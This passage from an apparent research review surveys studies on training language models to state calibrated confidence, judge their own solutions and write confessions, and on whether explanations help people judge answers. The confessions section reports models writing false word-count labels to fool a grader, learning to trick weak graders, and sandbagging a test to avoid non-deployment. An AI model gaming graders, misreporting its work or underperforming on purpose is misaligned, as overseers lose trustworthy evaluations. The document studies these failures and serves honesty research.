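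The results on unfamiliar questions do not have this problem. On SimpleQA, the 7B model got only 5% of the answers right. Its ECE was 0.789 after ordinary training, 0.464 with the best single-confidence method and 0.296 with CALIBER. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 84% after ordinary training and 35% with CALIBER. AUROC was 0.627 after ordinary training and 0.669 with CALIBER, so CALIBER made the model much less sure of its SimpleQA answers but only slightly better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The lower confidence is still useful to someone who asks many kinds of question, because the same model averaged close to 80% confidence on mathematics, where it was right 78% of the time.

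On the unfamiliar sets, reasoning through a question and answering it moved the 7B model's confidence in the right direction, but not by much. Its confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points between the two statements when its answer was right, and fell by 3.6 points when the answer was wrong.

Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to test whether each figure needs its own. On mathematics, the 7B model's ECE hardly changed, while the 30B model's rose from 0.022 to 0.087. Both models had a higher ECE with the swapped targets on all three unfamiliar sets, including TriviaQA, where the 30B model's rose from 0.111 to 0.256. The models gave the same two figures in the same places under both schemes, so the difference came from the reward.

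### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also train a model to give two confidence figures, one for its answer ($c_a$) and one for the reasoning behind it ($c_r$). They start from the RLCR reward and subtract a further penalty:

$$\begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

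The weights $\lambda_{\text{pos}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{neg}}$ set the strength of each part. The reward for a right answer is highest when the model is equally confident in the answer and the reasoning, and the penalty for a wrong answer is larger when the model has high confidence in its reasoning.

Unlike RLCR, this penalty rewards the model for stating a confidence below the true probability. If both weights are 1 and the model has a 60% chance of being right, it earns the most by reporting about 48% for the answer and 29% for the reasoning. Smaller weights reduce the effect, but any positive weights favour figures that are too low. A model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions will look better calibrated once the penalty lowers its stated confidence, even if it has learned nothing new about its errors.

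The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation. On six unfamiliar datasets, ECE was 0.20 with RLCR and 0.16 with RL-ARC, while AUROC was 0.54 with both. When Lee and Lee kept only the part of the penalty for wrong answers, ECE was 0.15, but when they kept only the part for right answers, it was 0.21, no better than with RLCR. The improvement in calibration therefore came from discouraging confidence in the reasoning behind wrong answers.

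The evidence for the method is stronger with Qwen3-8B, whose AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.83 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.69 on the unfamiliar sets. A uniform drop in confidence could not produce these gains. RL-ARC also kept slightly more accuracy than RLCR in every main comparison.

### Marking doubt during the reasoning

If a model could look up a missing fact while reasoning, a confidence figure given at the end comes too late to prompt the lookup. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence stated after the answer with a special marker that a model writes during its reasoning whenever it is unsure.

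When the model stated its confidence $q$ after answering, they gave it a reward of $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward in another form. On factual questions, accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that gave every answer 35.8% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model learned more than its average accuracy.

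The marker needed a different reward, which gave a right answer 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer −2 without it and 0 with it. Writing the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%, so the marker only sorts answers into doubtful and not doubtful.

Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7% after training. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this probably doesn't show better reasoning. Only 58.9% of the model's responses ended with an answer in the required form before training, compared with 99.9% afterwards. If the responses without such an answer were counted as wrong, accuracy among the rest was about 30% before training and 29% after.

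Guo and colleagues also used the marker to decide when to search for documents, by running a small classifier on the model's activations near the first marker. On a development set, this triggered searches for 88.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 15.1% for the untrained model. About 83% of the searches were for wrong answers. But searching every time would have produced a similar percentage if the development set was about as hard as the six main sets, where more than 70% of the answers were wrong.

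Confidence training left most of the model's activations similar and sharpened an existing pattern related to confidence, which fits the stored estimate that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma. This suggests that rewarding stated confidence mainly teaches a model to report information it already has. Marker training changed the later layers more.

### Learning to judge solutions

A model could also learn to judge its own answers simply as right or wrong. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. They rewarded one version only for solving the problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. The second version was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

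The table gives average accuracy and length over six mathematics tests. The last three columns show how often each model correctly judged solutions written by another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Size | Accuracy, trained to solve → to judge | Tokens, trained to solve → to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% → 21.7% | 1,604 → 1,227 | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
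| 3B | 28.5% → 29.5% | 3,273 → 1,936 | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% → 38.4% | 4,458 → 1,152 | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to judge solutions seems to carry over to solving problems. The models that practised only judging solutions wrote much less than those that practised solving problems, but solved about as many. One plausible reason is that checking a solution often means solving the problem again.

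The accuracy figures don't show how much either kind of training improved on the untrained models. For the 1.5B model, Chen and colleagues also report results from a majority vote over several attempts. On the MATH500 test, the untrained model scored 52.2%, the version trained to solve problems 54.2% and the version trained to judge answers 55.2%. Training to solve problems added only 2 points, so the version trained to judge didn't have to improve much to match it.

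Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not improve judgement. That holds for the two smaller models, but the 7B model judged almost as well after training on solving (68.8%) as after training on judging (69.5%). They tested no larger models, in which the difference might disappear.

Training the 7B model to judge also helped it recover from errors partway through a solution. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems, and each model continued from there. The version trained to judge recovered much more often than the untrained model, while the version trained to solve improved only slightly. Developers therefore seem able to train the kind of checking that ordinary models lacked in the tests of the self-correction blind spot. Here too, the training rewarded only the verdict, not the quality of a written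 explanation.

### Confessions

A model can also fail in ways that can't be found by comparing its answer with a single right one, such as breaking an instruction or tricking the program that grades it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to admit such failures. After answering, the model receives a new instruction to write a report, called a confession. In it, the model lists every instruction and goal that the answer should have met, states whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

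A separate model grades the confession for honesty and completeness. That grade never affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated. The training also doesn't require advance labels of whether the model broke a rule, whereas RLCR requires the right answer to every question.

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between exactly 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences without making sure the counts were right, which could fool a careless grader. In its confession, it reported that it had tried to alternate the lengths and failed.

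OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. That figure includes responses that broke no instruction, so the share of violations that the model failed to confess to was higher. If it broke instructions in a fifth of its responses, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of the violations.

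In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions, on tasks with word counts like those in the chef's letter. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted almost every violation.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that an honest confession tends to earn more reward than a dishonest one because honesty is easier. If an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, the trick earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the confession might also work half the time, but admitting it and pointing to the evidence should convince the grader more often.

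This argument applies only to faults the model detects. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed violations came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A reward for honesty encourages a model to report the faults it detects, but can't help it detect the others. In the trivia experiment with Gemma, the model still judged most of its wrong answers to be right when it reviewed them, so a perfectly honest confession would have left them out.

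Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Another model sorted the confessions by how clearly they admitted the misconduct that each test looked for. Training made little difference when there was no misconduct, because the untrained model seldom accused itself wrongly. When there was misconduct, the trained model more often stated plainly that it had failed a particular goal, whereas the untrained model tended to say it was unsure. In this case, asking for a confession was of some use even without training.

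Training appeared to make confessions worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. The model had read that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard many of these confessions as borderline cases, though the missing reason is often what a developer most needs to know.

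OpenAI also found that confessions work when the model answers without writing out a chain of thought. But they don't replace the chain of thought. When Barak and colleagues had another model detect whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer, it often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some cases. A confession follows a fixed form, so it may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

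### Describing what influenced an answer

To find out whether a hint influenced a model's answer, an experimenter can remove the hint and see whether the answer changes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used such experiments as training material in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added hints such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded what Qwen3-8B answered with and without them. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether and how the answer would change without the hint. The copy learned by imitating correct descriptions, without any reward.

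| Model that describes Qwen3-8B | Completely correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

Training clearly made the difference, since the untrained model could produce descriptions but they were rarely right. It predicted a changed answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the answer changed in about half. Its 8.9% accuracy probably understates what it knew, because answering "unchanged" every time should be right about half the time. Some of what the model learned in training may therefore have been the required form of the description.

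Li and colleagues take Qwen3-8B's lead over Llama-3.1-8B as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. They found a similar lead when the models predicted the effect of replacing some of Qwen3-8B's activations (64.0% against 54.1%). The lead in the hint experiment may have a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen3-8B can estimate what the original would say without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. It could therefore give accurate descriptions without any access to the process that led to the original answer.

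The trained copy also describes the original model rather than itself, because training changed the copy. A developer who wanted a model to describe its current behaviour would have to check that the descriptions still held after training. Li and colleagues measured only whether the descriptions were faithful, so the experiment does not show whether this training improves calibration. It could help indirectly, because a model that can detect that its answer depends entirely on a user's hint could limit its confidence in the answer to its confidence in the hint.

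## Whether explanations help people judge a model's answers

Even if a model reports its confidence and its faults accurately, the user still has to decide whether to accept the answer. An explanation can make people readier to accept answers in general, or it can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a reader accepts a share $r$ of a model's right answers and a share $w$ of its wrong ones. If half of the answers are right, the share that the reader judges correctly is

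$$\frac{r + (1 - w)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r - w}{2}$$

An explanation that raises both $r$ and $w$ by ten points makes the reader more trusting but no better at judging answers. The reader's judgement improves only if the gap $r - w$ widens.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test with a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. Eighty people, 16 in each of five groups, judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a dataset of statements that people wrote, using Wikipedia, to fool others. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on the same passages. The table shows the share of claims that people judged correctly.

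| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |

People who read the explanations accepted 87% of ChatGPT's correct verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, a gap of 22 points. People who read the passages never saw the verdict, but they reached the same conclusion 79% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong, a gap of 33 points. Their agreement with ChatGPT therefore depended more on whether it was right. The two groups were about equally accurate overall only because ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. If half of its verdicts had been wrong, the same rates would have given 61% accuracy with explanations and 66.5% with passages. Accepting every verdict would have given 78% accuracy, more than people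 achieved with the explanations. People were faster with explanations, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half.

Another group saw ChatGPT's arguments both for and against each claim. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. In arguing against it, ChatGPT counted proposed missions as visits and treated Neptune's 14 moons as contradicting "more than 13". Seeing both sides made people less likely to follow wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate than people who read the passages.

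*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. The experiment separately varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources.

Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less but reduced it on wrong ones, so they clearly widened the gap between the two. Both explanations and sources made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed a mistake.

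When Theta's answer was wrong, people relied on it less if the explanation contradicted itself than if the explanation was consistent or absent. The experimenters used contradictions that had arisen naturally in model responses instead of planting them, so the questions with contradictory explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the result suggests that an explanation with visible flaws can help a reader catch an error.

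### Arguments for and against the same answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that their participants would struggle to check. They recruited 25 high-school graduates for each of five conditions and showed them problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

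Some readers saw only the answer. Others also saw R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, or a justification by another model, DeepSeek V3, instructed to explain why the answer was correct. The last group saw a *dual explanation*, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong, with up to 250 words for each side.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
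|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only dual explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Every type of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and the gap was as wide with the full reasoning as with dual explanations. With summaries, people also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though the changes were smaller. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls *false trust*, was highest for readers who saw no explanation (47.3%, against 40.9% with dual explanations).

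Dual explanations widened the gap without raising the share of answers that readers accepted. Readers accepted 57.3% of all answers with a dual explanation, the same share as with the answer alone, but more of the accepted answers were right. With a justification, they accepted 66.0%. Palod and colleagues compare the dual explanation to peer review, where an editor weighs a paper's strengths against its weaknesses. A one-sided justification gives the reader no weaknesses to weigh, and DeepSeek V3 had to write one for every answer, including the wrong ones.

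However, each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so the seven-point drop in accepted wrong answers is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

The reasons given against an answer can also have little substance. R1 correctly evaluated one integral as $\pi^2/4 - 2$. The case against this answer was that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or get a sign wrong, which would give $\pi^2/4 + 2$, but there was no claim that R1 had made either mistake. This resembles the vague complaints o3-mini made when it had to look for flaws in its own chemistry answer. Such warnings may only make readers more cautious about all answers, right or wrong.

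Readers were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They said the justification helped them understand how the model reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, even though a different model had written the justification. When readers found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. By these figures, R1 was right in about 44% of the cases that readers called unhelpful and 55% of the others, so reasoning that is hard to follow may be a weak sign that the answer is wrong.

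*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) also found that people rated R1's reasoning as harder to understand and more tiring than summaries or after-the-fact explanations of it. But other models were more accurate when trained on the full reasoning than on the summaries or explanations, so the best text for training a model may be a poor one to show users.

### People's confidence in work they do with a model

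Users often want help reaching their own answer rather than judging the model's. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 559 people worked through ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. For each problem, participants had to consult a model at least once, then give their own answer and a confidence rating. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had got right.

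One group saw only the model's answers. A second saw a summary of its reasoning and the answer. A third saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to see the answer, a step meant to encourage them to think for themselves. The experimenters had picked problems on which the models alone got five out of ten right.

| Measure | Answer only | Summary alongside | Full reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
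| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Average confidence per problem | 80.7% | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |
| AUROC | 0.586 | 0.587 | 0.562 |

All three groups were overconfident, and their confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers. Always reporting 50% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.25, better than any group's average. People's estimates of their total scores barely correlated with their actual scores (about 0.1 or less).

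The full reasoning made people more overconfident, almost entirely because it lowered their accuracy. Their accuracy was seven points lower than the answer-only group's, while their average confidence was within half a point of that group's.

It is also unclear whether the reasoning itself lowered accuracy. GPT-5's full reasoning is not available, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group and GPT-5 for the other two. The two models scored the same on these problems, but they may differ in how clearly they write or how they respond to follow-up questions. The button may also have mattered, since participants could answer without pressing it.

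The summary group is the better test because it used the same model as the answer-only group. Summaries had no detectable effect on accuracy or discrimination, but they raised trust in the model from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale, and people enjoyed the interaction more. Across the groups, people who enjoyed it more also tended to overestimate their scores more, although that correlation can't show which caused which.

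The reasoning may have helped so little because many people relied on the model rather than comparing its answers with their own. In written comments, 35.3% of the full-reasoning group described using the model as their main source of answers, while 20.8% described forming their own answer and then comparing it with the model's. In the summary group, the figures were 27.5% and 28.6%. Fernandes and colleagues therefore suggest asking users for their own reasoning before showing them the model's.

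### Locating a faulty step

A careful reader might look for the step that went wrong rather than accept or reject a whole answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested which written form of reasoning makes such errors easiest to find. They had GPT-5 solve short arithmetic, logic and multi-step factual problems, with its reasoning written in six formats. They then inserted one wrong calculation or false premise into some of the solutions and asked 50 participants to look for errors.

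| Format | False alarms on correct solutions | Errors located | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Chain of thought chosen by majority vote | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| A plan, then the solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| A general template, then its application | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

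The ordinary chain of thought did best on both measures, although slightly more people preferred the version with a plan. A plan makes a solution look organised, but it doesn't make a wrong number in the middle easier to see. Lim and colleagues also asked people which steps mattered most, and their answers agreed only modestly in every format.

The differences in false alarms may be due to chance. Each participant searched one solution in each format, so each format received about 50 judgements, split between faulty and correct solutions. Rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would correspond to false alarms on 2 of 26 correct solutions and 5 of 24. The difference in located errors between the ordinary chain of thought and the version with a plan is too large to attribute to chance.

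Lim and colleagues report that the explanation formats people say help them differ sharply from those that do. For locating errors, people most often chose the series of smaller problems, which received 13 of 50 votes. That format produced the most false alarms, but people also located 90.5% of the errors in it, so their preference was largely justified.

The task was easier than everyday checking in one respect, because each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. Someone who noticed that two solutions gave different numbers could find the mistake by comparing them, whereas an ordinary user usually has only one solution.

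### Error verifiability

These experiments measure particular groups of readers. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) wanted to score the model's justifications instead. They score *error verifiability*, which is how well a justification lets a reader judge whether the answer is correct.

Simply counting correct judgements would be misleading. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts everything is right 90% of the time as well, however bad the justifications are. Zhu and colleagues therefore first have a reader judge each answer without its justification. This sorts the answers into four groups: right answers that the reader accepted ($\text{TP}$) or rejected ($\text{FN}$), and wrong answers that the reader accepted ($\text{FP}$) or rejected ($\text{TN}$). They then measure the share of correct judgements with the justification in each group,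 and average the four shares:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{TP}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}}\right)$$

A reader who accepts every answer scores 1 in the two groups of right answers and 0 in the other two, for an overall score of 0.5. A reader who ignores the justifications and keeps every earlier judgement also scores 0.5. A reader scores higher only if the justifications lead them to correct some wrong judgements without reversing too many right ones.

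Zhu and colleagues used three small commercial models as readers, because having people score so many answers would have been impractical. They followed two open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through successive stages of training. Accuracy rose by as much as 56 points on school mathematics, but verifiability hardly changed and sometimes fell.

The clearest drop in readers' ability to catch errors came after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs. Readers who had first accepted a wrong answer to a school problem caught the error 71.7% of the time with Tulu 3.1's justifications from before this training, and 60.2% of the time with those from after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all justifications more fluent, including those for wrong answers, which removed signs of error.

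Among seven models, the larger, more accurate ones, such as Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, tended to have lower verifiability than small ones such as OLMo 2, mainly because readers missed more of their errors. The stronger models' remaining errors are probably on harder questions, where any reader would struggle, so this result may not mean that they argue more deceptively. Sorting answers by the reader's first judgement corrects for only some of this difference in difficulty.

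Rewriting justifications in a simpler or more orderly style did not reliably help, and neither did adding expressions of doubt where the model was unsure. Zhu and colleagues ranked responses by the model's confidence, measured in three ways that included stated confidence and token probability, and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain. Hedging all of the responses or none usually worked best, and the gain was typically below 0.02. If confidence had identified the errors well, hedging only the least confident responses should have worked best.

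New information did help. In mathematics, verifiability rose by 0.024 to 0.083 when a model compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. Comparing attempts did not work reliably for factual questions, but verifiability rose by 0.026 to 0.086 when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text.

### Readers who could check the answers

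One objection to the discouraging results is that many readers had no way to check what they read. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. If this is why the results were discouraging, explanations should help more where answers are easier to check. The table lists the experiments that compared accuracy with and without an explanation, roughly from the easiest answers to check to the hardest.

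| Readers and task | Means of checking | Accuracy without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Students judging mathematics answers (Zhu and colleagues) | Could usually solve the problem | 83.6% → 80.9% |
| People solving logic problems (Fernandes and colleagues, summaries) | All the information was in the problem | 61.8% → 61.1% |
| People judging Wikipedia claims (Si and colleagues) | General knowledge | 59% → 74% |
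| School graduates judging exam answers (Palod and colleagues) | Very little | 53.8% → 56.2% to 60.4% |

The pattern is closer to the opposite of what the objection predicts. The 19 students in the first row had passed a mathematics test and could work out almost everything in the justifications themselves. The drop in that row is about four judgements out of 152, which is too small to be evidence of harm. People judging Wikipedia claims gained the most, but the explanations they saw came with ChatGPT's verdict, which was useful in itself.

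Comparisons within single experiments also show that explanations helped more when readers judged less accurately without them. Zhu and colleagues had models judge the same mathematics answers under two conditions. Justifications raised the models' accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% when they had to judge immediately, but only from 85.0% to 90.8% when they could do some working first. Palod and colleagues asked people how well they knew each problem. Those who said they knew the answer judged 80.0% correctly without an explanation, and no kind of explanation improved on that. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem went from 46.7% without an explanation to between 51.2% and 58.9% with one, depending on the kind of explanation.

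But solving a problem is different from checking an explanation, and someone who can solve the problem hardly needs the explanation. The objection makes more sense for people who couldn't easily solve it but could recognise a bad step or look up a claim, and the evidence for them is more favourable. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who thought they might solve a problem given more time judged 47.4% of answers correctly from the answer alone and 64.0% with a dual explanation, the largest gain in any of the three groups. These groups are small, though, and people sorted themselves into them.

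Explanations are also easier to check in mathematics than on factual questions, because a reader can recalculate a sum on the page but can't confirm a date by rereading it. For the three small models that Zhu and colleagues tried to improve, verifiability was between 0.73 and 0.78 on mathematics and between 0.63 and 0.69 on factual questions. On factual questions, readers did better when they had something beyond the explanation: sources in Kim and colleagues' study, Wikipedia passages in Si and colleagues', and marks from a fact-checker in Zhu and colleagues'.

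Two of these experiments kept the task the same but varied how people could check the answers. Kim and colleagues added clickable sources to some answers, and Si and colleagues gave their fifth group both the Wikipedia passages and an explanation. That group followed wrong explanations less often than people who saw only the explanation, but was not detectably more accurate than people who saw only the passages. An explanation did help people who otherwise had only the claim. Fernandes and colleagues propose a similar test for a model's written reasoning, in which a calculator, a test of the code or a web search would be one click away for some problems and unavailable for others.

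## The model and its reader compared

The experiments on readers measured how well people judged a model's answers, but most did not measure how well the model judged the same answers. Comparing how much an explanation helps the reader and the model requires both measurements. A few studies take both, use a second model as the reader, or replace one model's explanations with another's.

### The same answers judged by a model and by people

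*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and their confidence was measured as the token probability of the letter they chose. GPT-4o mini answered 336 short trivia questions, then judged whether each answer was true or false. Its confidence was measured as the probability of "true".

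Each model then had to explain its answers. A group of 122 people read the questions and explanations, without seeing the model's confidence, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

| Model that answered | ECE, model | ECE, readers | AUROC, model | AUROC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

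Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in ECE the calibration gap and the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap. The discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models, and readers did only a little better than guessing. The calibration gap was large for the two older models but only 0.024 for GPT-4o mini, which was itself somewhat underconfident. (Some of the discrimination gap may come from rounding. People tend to reuse figures such as 80%, and the formula in the paper gives a tie no credit instead of half a point.)

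The models' own AUROC is unremarkable. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average of 0.79 for a well-known method of measuring uncertainty. In its example of such imperfect discrimination, a model with well-calibrated confidence had to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

The two gaps measure how much worse readers are than the model at judging whether its answers are correct. They don't show whether explaining helps the model, because Steyvers and colleagues recorded its confidence before it wrote the explanation and did not ask again afterwards. They also had no group that saw the answer alone, so the readers' AUROC of about 0.59 could be better or worse than it would have been without an explanation.

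### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second set of experiments, 179 people read explanations of different lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The shortest explanations contained only the answer and the statement of certainty.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. Both figures are low partly because the experimenters varied the wording regardless of the model's confidence, so the wording was often misleading.

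Steyvers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept a rating only if the reader had seen "not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, or "sure" when it was above 75%. Among the remaining ratings, readers' AUROC was 0.694 for GPT-3.5, 0.652 for PaLM 2 and 0.689 for GPT-4o mini. This filtering closed between a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap. Readers' ECE fell for all three models, and for GPT-4o mini it was lower (0.111) than the model's own.

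These figures are somewhat optimistic because the experimenters chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers' AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still above the 0.589 with ordinary explanations.

Matched wording helps because it shows readers roughly how confident the model is, which a printed percentage could also do. The reasons in the explanation add little to this, since the model wrote reasons to suit whatever level of certainty the prompt requested. In one question, two carts collided and stuck together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then had the same velocity. When prompted to explain briefly why it was not sure, it gave a muddled reason about momentum and then endorsed a wrong option.

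Matching the wording helped readers judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could tell more often that the model was probably wrong, but they still did not know which answer was right.

### A second model that reads the reasoning

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma tested what the model itself gains from reasoning. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 270 open-ended questions and controlled how long it reasoned before giving an answer and a confidence. If it tried to stop early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. For comparison, they had the model answer each question ten times without reasoning, grouped the answers by meaning, and measured how widely they were spread across the groups. This measure, called semantic entropy, used about as many tokens as 200 tokens of reasoning. Each cell gives accuracy, then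 AUROC.

| Questions | No reasoning | About 200 tokens of reasoning | Ten short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 51%, 0.66 | 53%, 0.84 | 47%, 0.89 |
| Mathematical | 27%, 0.59 | 56%, 0.73 | 25%, 0.86 |

On factual questions, reasoning barely changed the model's accuracy but made it much better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues found a smaller improvement of the same kind in this model. Having the model give ten short answers without arguments worked at least as well. Both methods bring out other answers the model might have given.

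Podolak and Verma then tested whether someone else could get the same information from the text. In their illustration, the model considers where the computing pioneer Charles Babbage was born, suggests Cambridge, wonders about London, and settles on Cambridge with 80% confidence. A second model, GPT-4o mini, reads only the reasoning and predicts the final answer, giving Cambridge 90% and London 10%. Its uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities,

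$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which is about 0.47 here. It would be 0 if the reader were certain and 1 if it gave each city 50%.

When the reasoning was about 3,400 tokens long, the first model's stated confidence identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.851, and the reader's uncertainty did so with an AUROC of 0.841. Podolak and Verma conclude that the reasoning text contains almost all of the information behind the model's confidence.

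This conclusion has two problems. First, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so the model and its reader often differed on which answers were doubtful, even though they were about equally good at finding errors overall. Second, the reader had unintended help. It chose from a list of the answers mentioned in the reasoning, and the instructions for making that list were to add the correct answer if it was missing. Suppose the reasoning mentions only Cambridge. If Cambridge is right, the list contains Cambridge and "unknown". If London is right, the list also contains London. So the reader gets an extra option only when the model is wrong, which probably makes its AUROC too high, though the paper gives no way to estimate by how much.

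### Whether the improvement requires self-knowledge

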